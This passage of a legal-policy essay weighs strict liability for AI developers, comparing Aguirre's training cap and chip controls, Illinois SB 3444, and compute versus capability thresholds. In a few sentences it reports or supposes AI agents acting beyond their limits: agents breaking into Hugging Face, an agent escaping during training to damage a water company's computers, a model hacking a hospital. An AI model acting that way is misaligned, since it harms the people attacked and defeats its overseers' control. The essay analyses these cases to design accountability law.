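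The forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) quotes Politico Pro as reporting that the bill had no congressional sponsor when it came out. The group later replaced it with a bill that based permits on independent private audits. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) presents this later bill alongside liability reform and hardware monitoring.

### Aguirre's cap on training

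"How to not build AGI", a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), proposes banning the largest training runs. Aguirre defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at the same time.

Governments would start by capping training at 10^27 operations and the speed at which a model could run at 10^20 operations a second. Training at that speed would reach the training cap in about 116 days. Companies would have to register any training run above 10^25 operations.

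Below the cap, the duties depend on what the model can do. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* require registration before training if a system will be strong in two of the three qualities. If it will be strong in all three, a national authority must first approve the developer's safety and security plan. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks with little human oversight. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face over several days would presumably count as strongly autonomous.

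His liability rule treats the "creation and operation" of an AGI system as abnormally dangerous and makes the companies that create or host it strictly, jointly and severally liable. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A developer could return to ordinary negligence law by claiming one of several exemptions (safe harbours). One covers systems that fall short in at least one of the three qualities, and another covers systems that the developer can show are safe and controllable. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the evidence.

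Small models also have a safe harbour, with a limit at least ten times lower than the caps, so no higher than 10^26 training operations. To use it, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of its computing. It could therefore know before training whether it qualified, which it could not if the safe harbour depended on the finished model being weak or controllable.

Keep the Future Human counts operations more broadly than the bills discussed so far. The total for a fine-tuned model includes the original training, and the total for a small model taught with the help of a large one includes the training of both. If Birch spends 5 × 10^24 operations on fine-tuning Alder's model, Birch's version counts as 3.05 × 10^26 and is too large for the safe harbour. This would close the gap that Birch could use in Rhode Island's 2025 bill. The rule would also cover Alder if Alder used its large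 model to train a small one that was good at designing viruses.

Aguirre doesn't think liability is enough to prevent large disasters. Lawsuits take years, and he expects the payments to mean little to the companies. He values liability mainly because legislators could clarify it quickly while they worked on regulation. He also wants the law to let judges order a halt to training that endangers the public. A court could then act before anyone was hurt, though someone would have to find out about the training run in time and persuade a judge that it was dangerous.

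Both courts and hardware controls would enforce the cap. Manufacturers would build controls into AI chips so that a large cluster needed regular permission from a remote supervisor, and a training run would stop if that permission lapsed. This would apply to clusters capable of 10^18 operations a second, which Keep the Future Human equates very roughly with a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips. The controls depend on cooperation from the few companies that make the chips, and eventually on an agreement between the United States and China. Alder's run of 3 × 10^26 operations would be well below the cap.

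### A threshold that protects the developer

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, and it used a similar threshold to decide which developers qualified. Quartz (2026) reported that the bill covered any model built with more than $100 million of computing. The bill itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), also covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

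In return for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The shield covered only mass casualties or $1 billion of property damage, and only if the harm involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield might not apply if a criminal directed a model step by step in an attack on a power grid.

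The threshold would have given developers a reason to train larger models. Suppose a company plans a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations costing $90 million. If the model helps someone release a nerve agent, the company can be sued for negligence. The company could pass 10^26 operations and gain the liability shield by adding a little more training, although the extra training would not make the model safer.

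The best case for the bill is that it rewarded developers for making and following safety plans, and spared them from satisfying many different sets of rules. A developer with a suitable protocol could qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, and the act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules. These are reasonable aims, but a legislature could pursue them without taking away victims' negligence claims.

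OpenAI, which supported the bill, had previously opposed bills that could have made AI companies liable. Several policy experts considered this bill more extreme than others OpenAI had supported, according to a WIRED report reproduced in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Reckless developers would still have been liable, so Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez exaggerated when he called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). But recklessness is much harder to prove than negligence.

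The bill never got out of committee. The Senate extended its deadline three times, then returned it on 22 May 2026 to the Assignments committee, where it had started (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Legislators instead passed a bill, with AI companies' support, that requires annual independent audits of major developers (Governing, *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*). The governor signed it in July (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

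### What Alder must do before pressing start

The table applies each proposal to Alder's planned run of 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Proposal | What Alder must do before the run |
|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Nothing |
| Weil's compulsory insurance | Buy cover that matches the abilities it expects the model to have |
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | Register its plan, or get a training permit if the model is high-concern |
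| Aguirre's plan | Register the run, get permission to use the chips, and get its safety plan approved if it expects to build AGI |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nothing, since the conditions for the shield apply at release |

A legislature could require permits or insurance and leave negligence law as it is. None of the duties in the table requires a court to find that training is like blasting.

Insurers and licensing officials have to rely on forecasts of what a model will do, whereas a court awarding damages can look at what it did. Before training, the developer may be badly wrong about the model's future abilities, but it knows roughly how many operations it plans to use. A compute threshold is therefore more useful in a rule that applies before training than in one that applies after harm, provided that the number of operations is a reasonable guide to the danger.

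## Whether a threshold of 10^26 operations picks out the dangerous models

Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it is becoming less reliable. Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggest that most of the best models released up to September 2025 used fewer than 10^26 operations. At least one leading Chinese model released since then seems to have used about a tenth of the threshold. A developer usually knows before training whether a model will cross the threshold, but in close cases, whether it does depends on how the law counts operations.

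### Counting the operations

The European Commission (2025) has issued guidelines on counting operations under the European Union's AI Act. For an ordinary language model it accepts this approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, each about the size of a short word. For each token, training takes about six operations per weight, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weight. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, so for those models the calculation should count only the weights used, called the active parameters.

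Suppose a company called Elm trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Elm then uses another 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. If those count toward the threshold, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and Elm is over it.

The Commission's other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission's worked example assumes that chips achieve half their peak. At that rate, 25,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 94 days. This method would suit a plaintiff, since a cloud company's bills may show how many chips ran and for how long.

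Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts a developer's best estimate if it is accurate to within 30 per cent, partly because some developers have to estimate compute before training ends. Elm could report 9.6 × 10^25 in good faith when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^26. An error of that size is tolerable when the only consequence is a notice to a regulator. In a lawsuit it could determine whether an injured person is compensated, so the court would have to settle on a figure.

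### What belongs in the total

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information. It does not make them strictly liable, but a legislature that wanted to might copy its definitions. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and developers of models above it have duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The table compares the European Commission's rules for counting operations with the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

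| Computing spent on | California's SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data that is not public | Not mentioned | Counts, including data the developer throws away |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Training a separate model to score attempts | Not mentioned | Does not count |
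| Testing the model | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | Not mentioned | Does not count |

Elm exceeds 10^26 operations under both sets of rules. It would fall below that threshold if only pretraining counted, as Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that the research linking compute to ability measured only pretraining, that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining, and that recounting every fine-tuned version would be a burden.

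Counting only pretraining compute was reasonable in 2024 but is much less so now, because it may leave out far more than it did then. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new reinforcement learning methods appeared around September 2024 and made it worth using far more compute after pretraining. Epoch cites an estimate that this compute is growing tenfold every four months, but doubts that such growth can last much more than a year.

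The term "reinforcement learning" is also ambiguous, because the model's attempts and the adjustments to its weights both take computing. Suppose Elm spent 8 × 10^24 of its operations on the attempts and 2 × 10^24 on the adjustments. If a statute counted only operations that directly change the weights, Elm's total would be 9.8 × 10^25, below the threshold again. SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which seems to cover both steps. A liability statute should state explicitly that both count, because a company facing a large claim would certainly dispute it.

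SB 53 handles timing better than Rhode Island's 2025 bill. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. In a liability statute, that wording would cover an agent that escaped in the first week of a run, whereas under the Rhode Island bill the developer could have argued that the model had not yet passed the threshold. SB 53 also requires that the company itself has used, or intends to use, that much computing, so Birch, the small company that fine-tuned Alder's model with little computing in the earlier examples, would not qualify.

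### When a cost test replaces the compute test

Rhode Island's 2025 bill also required the computing to cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26-operation run would cost about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call rather optimistic. A run at the 10^26 threshold might therefore have fallen outside the bill.

Whether the bill covers a developer depends on how efficiently it uses its chips. At $1.80 per chip-hour, $70 million buys about 39 million chip-hours, so the chips would have to run at roughly 72 per cent of their peak speed to complete the training run. At the 50 per cent in the Commission's example, the run takes 56 million chip-hours and costs $101 million. The bill would then cover an inefficient developer but exempt an efficient one whose model could be identical.

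Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At $1.80 an hour and half of peak speed, Alder's run of 3 × 10^26 operations costs about $303 million. If the trend continued, the same run would cost about $152 million after 2.1 years and $76 million after 4.2, when the bill would no longer cover it. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost tests, the effective threshold would by then have risen to about 4 × 10^26 operations without an amendment.

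A legislature could let officials update the thresholds, but it would have to include the cost threshold as well as the number of operations. One version of California's vetoed SB 1047 let a state body reset the number of operations from 2027 but left the $100 million cost threshold in place, according to the California State Assembly. Under that wording, lowering the number of operations would not have covered any more models if the cost threshold still excluded them.

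### Which real models are over the line

Developers seldom publish a model's total training compute, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch grades its estimates by how precise it thinks they are. The table also includes a calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026.

| Model | Operations | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26, graded high-precision | Yes |
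| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, graded speculative | Unclear |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25, graded low-precision | Unclear |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No figure, but probably less than GPT-4.5 | Probably not |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 9.4 × 10^24 | No |

Epoch AI has described Grok 4's training run as the largest known. The two Grok models are easy to classify because their estimated compute is more than four times the threshold, so a moderate error in the estimates would not put them below it.

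It is hard to tell whether Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold. According to Epoch's notes, its training compute was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold. When a developer reveals too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, above the threshold.

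Epoch's other remarks about GPT-4.5 also suggest a higher number. Its article on GPT-5 uses rough figures of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining and $500 million for training Grok 4. If a dollar bought as much computing in both cases, $200 million paid for about 2 × 10^26 operations. So expert witnesses for the plaintiff and for OpenAI could both rely on Epoch and reach opposite conclusions.

Epoch says only that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on useful tasks such as coding, so a hacker would probably prefer it, even though it is the more likely of the two to be under the threshold. GPT-5 was not unusual, since Epoch noted that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which puts most of those models below about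 6.3 × 10^25.

DeepSeek has published the figures needed to estimate how much compute it used to pretrain V4 Pro. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active on any token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on a little over 32 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the active parameters and the tokens gives about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. An expert who mistakenly used all 1.6 trillion parameters would get 3 × 10^26 and put the model over the threshold. The published figures leave out reinforcement learning, but that would have had to use more than nine times as much compute as pretraining to bring the total to 10^26.

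In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. That would put them roughly level with the frontier models of December 2025 to March 2026. Grok 3 is older, having come out in February 2025. If V4 Pro is among the models the Institute meant, it is probably better at hacking than Grok 3, though it took about a fiftieth of the compute to train. A 10^26 threshold would make xAI strictly liable for Grok 3 but would not cover V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download.

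### Proving the number in court

Where no public estimate exists, a victim suing under a statute with a compute threshold would have to show that the model more likely than not crossed it, which is the usual standard of proof in a civil case. The victim would first need enough facts to keep a judge from dismissing the claim, and an outside estimate might suffice. The court could then order the developer to hand over its training records. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. If a developer trains on its own chips, there is no cloud company to confirm the amount.

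California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives victims limited help in showing that a model was above the threshold. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but the report need not state how many operations were used in training. Because the Act requires reports only for models above 10^26 operations, a developer that published one would find it awkward to tell a court that its model was below the threshold, although it could say that it had published the report as a precaution.

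A plaintiff suing over GPT-5 would start with Epoch's view that training it probably took less compute than training GPT-4.5, whose own total is uncertain. That would do little to show that GPT-5 crossed the threshold. Someone harmed by GPT-6 Astra could cite the same article's forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but a forecast is weak evidence of what a company later did.

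A legislature could avoid much of the dispute over whether a model crossed the threshold by presuming that it did unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer has the training logs, so it could answer truthfully with little effort. Without this presumption, victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would have to prove how many operations the training used, while the developer held most of the evidence.

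### Why compute keeps getting less informative

Heim and Koessler argue that more compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, that models with lower loss tend to have more abilities, and that models with more abilities tend to be riskier. Each link is imperfect. Models get worse at some tasks as they grow, at least for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The risk from a given ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk".

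The relationship between compute and ability also changes over time. Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year to a third of the previous year's level. A model that took 10^26 operations at the start would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If the original model was dangerous enough to justify strict liability, a model with the same abilities trained two years later would fall well below the threshold.

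The compute needed to reach a given level of performance can also fall suddenly. Epoch estimates that new methods of reinforcement learning cut the pretraining needed by about a factor of ten. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain could be matched by one that cost $20 million, with $2 million spent on improving the model afterwards in both cases. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks. But if it is even roughly right, this one change of method weakened the threshold about as much as two years of the steady improvement in the example.

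Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe several other ways to get more ability from less training, such as distillation, in which a developer uses one model to teach another. They estimate that distillation and similar kinds of reuse can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and they recommend that regulators account for this reduction when they count compute.

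How much this matters under a legal rule depends on which operations the rule counts. In the earlier example, Alder trained a small model with 10^25 operations, and it turned out to be good at designing viruses. Suppose Alder had used its large model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, to teach the small one.

| Rule | Total for the small model |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, if teaching counts for nothing | 10^25 |
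| EU guidelines | 10^25, plus the cost of generating any private training data |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Up to 10^26, after allowing for a tenfold saving |
| Keep the Future Human | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The extra computation that the EU counts can be small. If the large model has 400 billion active parameters and generates 2 trillion tokens for the small one, generating them takes about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. The Commission also counts samples that the developer discards. If Alder kept only the best tenth of the large model's output, producing the same 2 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than training the small model itself. Training the large model would still not count toward the small model's total.

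The total in *Keep the Future Human* is the only one clearly above 10^26, and it is the hardest to prove. A victim would have to find out which models were trained on which other models' outputs, and a company that trained on another company's outputs might not know how much computing went into them.

A developer can also enlarge a smaller trained model instead of starting from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces the computing needed by 20 to 76 per cent, so a result that would normally take 10^26 operations might take between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. The Commission's rules would also count the computing used to train the smaller model. SB 53 seems to do much the same when a developer modifies an earlier model.

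The hardest method for a training threshold to address is using more compute after training. A model can often solve a harder problem if it works on it for longer or makes many attempts. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of compute each time a model runs can often replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 10^24 operations might then match one trained with 10^26. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer using a thousand times as much compute costs $10, which would not deter anyone planning to attack a hospital.

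Part of a model's danger depends on how much computing an attacker later chooses to spend on using it, perhaps years after the training run. The size of the run therefore doesn't settle how dangerous the model will be, which is another reason to doubt that training is the right activity for the law to single out.

### Moving the threshold

A legislature might lower the threshold regularly if the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it: experience may show that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, people may get better at defending themselves, and small companies will cross a fixed threshold as compute gets cheaper.

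The number of models above the threshold could grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (with a range of about 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. These projections extended a trend in which the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4.6 a year. Four months later, Epoch reported that compute for the best models had grown more slowly than one might have expected. The number of models above the threshold still seems likely to rise, though perhaps later than projected.

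SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, from the start of 2027, whether to change the law's definition so that it still applies to models "at the frontier". Such updates make sense for a law meant to warn the public about the newest models, but less sense for compensation, because the number of better models in existence has little to do with how dangerous the model that injured someone was. If the threshold rose tenfold to keep up with the frontier, a model that justified strict liability one year could be exempt the next. That would be reasonable only if defences had improved in the meantime.

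California's legislature found that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. Epoch AI, in a review of its work in 2025, said any ability that appeared at the frontier was likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. A legislature that waits for its annual report may therefore act after a new ability has spread.

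If the threshold changes over time, the law must also specify which date's threshold applies. Suppose Alder trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2027, when the threshold is 10^26, and someone misuses the model in 2029, after the threshold has risen to 5 × 10^26. If the law is meant to influence Alder's decision to train the model, the court should apply the 2027 threshold. Otherwise Alder could train the model in the hope that a later change would excuse it.

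### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A statute could make developers strictly liable for models with that degree of hacking ability, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. It would cover a model that reached the same level with 10^25 operations and exclude a very large model that could only make videos.

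When OpenAI began training Astra, it could only forecast the model's capabilities. A developer can test partly trained versions, but by then it will have spent much of the training budget. Classifying a model by its capabilities after training can still affect whether the company releases it, who gets access, and how well the company guards the weights. A capability threshold therefore fits strict liability for release or storage much better than strict liability for training.

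Suppose an agent escapes during a training run and damages a water company's computers, and two months later its developer rates the model Critical. If strict liability depends on the rating, it doesn't cover the water company's loss, because the damage happened before the model was rated. If liability depends on what the model could do, the company can use the later tests as evidence that the model already had the ability when it escaped. The statute should therefore base liability on the ability and treat the rating as evidence of it.

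This would also reduce a company's incentive to underrate its own model. If a high rating makes the company strictly liable, it has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to decide that a borderline result falls just short. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer might be able to change a model's benchmark score without changing its abilities much, whereas it can't easily cut compute without losing some ability. They also think testers should try to draw out everything a model can do, including by fine-tuning it. A company might do this half-heartedly if finding more abilities meant paying more in damages.

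Courts would have trouble applying a definition based on capabilities. Ramakrishnan's difficulty over which hacking skills are dangerous enough remains even if a company has named one of its capability levels. Other developers may use different tests, or none, and a judge would then have to compare models that had not been measured the same way. The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids naming particular skills by requiring that the model be capable of causing a catastrophe, but a victim might be able to prove that capability only by pointing to the catastrophe that occurred.

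One advantage of a capability threshold over a compute threshold is that it specifies the danger. If the law made the developer strictly liable because the model was exceptionally good at hacking, it could limit that liability to harm from hacking. A patient who got bad medical advice from the same model would need another claim. This follows the principle in section 29 of the Third Restatement that liability should be limited to harm from the risks that justified it. A court can't tell from a threshold of 10^26 operations which risks the legislature had in mind.

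The same approach could deal with small specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this made sense, because data quality seems to matter more for such tools and many people can afford to train them. At their estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^23 would cost about $70,000.

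### What a mistake costs in a damages rule

Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. They would then use capability tests to decide what safeguards a developer must adopt. But they write that tort law "should of course not hinge on compute thresholds", and don't defend the point. The obvious defence is that a court, unlike a regulator, already knows which model did the harm.

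That is a good argument against using compute to decide whether a model was dangerous, but a weaker one against using it to decide which developers' victims don't have to prove negligence. Any such rule needs a threshold, and a badly placed threshold does different damage in a lawsuit than in a licensing system.

Suppose 100 models cross the threshold and 95 of them never hurt anyone. If the law requires a $5 million safety review for each model, the developers of the harmless ones spend $475 million. Under strict liability they pay no damages, because nobody has a loss to claim for. They may still pay for insurance and for lawyers to defeat weak claims, and some may hesitate to train a model. But insurance should be cheap if the insurer can tell that the model is harmless.

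The threshold can also miss a dangerous model, which makes it harder for victims to get compensation. Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations breaks into a hospital's systems on its own and causes $1 billion of harm. The hospital and its patients have to prove that the developer was careless. If they have a 40 per cent chance of doing so, they would recover $400 million on average, but in most cases they would get nothing. If the model had been trained with just over 10^26 operations, they would only have had to prove that it caused the harm.

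Strict liability also changes the developer's incentives. If the developer thought beforehand that there was a 1 per cent chance of this accident, the expected harm was $10 million. Under strict liability it would pay up to $10 million for a precaution that removed the risk. Under negligence law, if its chance of losing in court was 40 per cent whatever it did, it would pay only up to $4 million. Negligence law gives a stronger incentive where precautions help to persuade a jury, but it has little effect on precautions that a jury would never hear about.

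A liability statute can probably set a lower threshold than a licensing statute, because damages fall only on developers whose models do harm. Heim and Koessler generally advise a higher threshold for stricter requirements, but they are discussing duties that every covered developer must carry out, so their advice does not directly apply to strict liability.

The threshold should not be set too low. Most models are neither harmless nor disastrous, and Ramakrishnan's objection about useful products gets stronger as a lower threshold covers more of them. It would also cover small companies that could pay very little in damages. In May 2025, Epoch counted at least 324 models likely trained with more than 10^23 operations, and a university could afford to train one.

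Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Elm could reduce its total from 1.06 × 10^26 operations to exactly 10^26, which is not "greater than" the threshold, by training on 37.5 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. Using less compute generally makes a model less capable, as Heim and Koessler say, but the loss from dropping 6 per cent of the text would probably be slight. Elm would therefore escape strict liability while making the public hardly any safer.

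The EU's rules are harder to dodge in this way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model above 10^25 operations has extra duties by default, but it can argue that the model lacks the abilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also impose them on the developer of a model below the threshold if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent.

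A liability statute could borrow this structure. Above 10^26 operations, the court would presume that strict liability applied unless the developer proved that the model lacked the relevant dangerous ability. Below the threshold, a victim could still establish strict liability by proving that the model had that ability. Elm would then gain very little by leaving out 2.5 trillion tokens, and victims of a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro could at least argue for strict liability. But a company just below the threshold could no longer be sure that it was exempt, and its victims would need expensive experts to show what the model could do.
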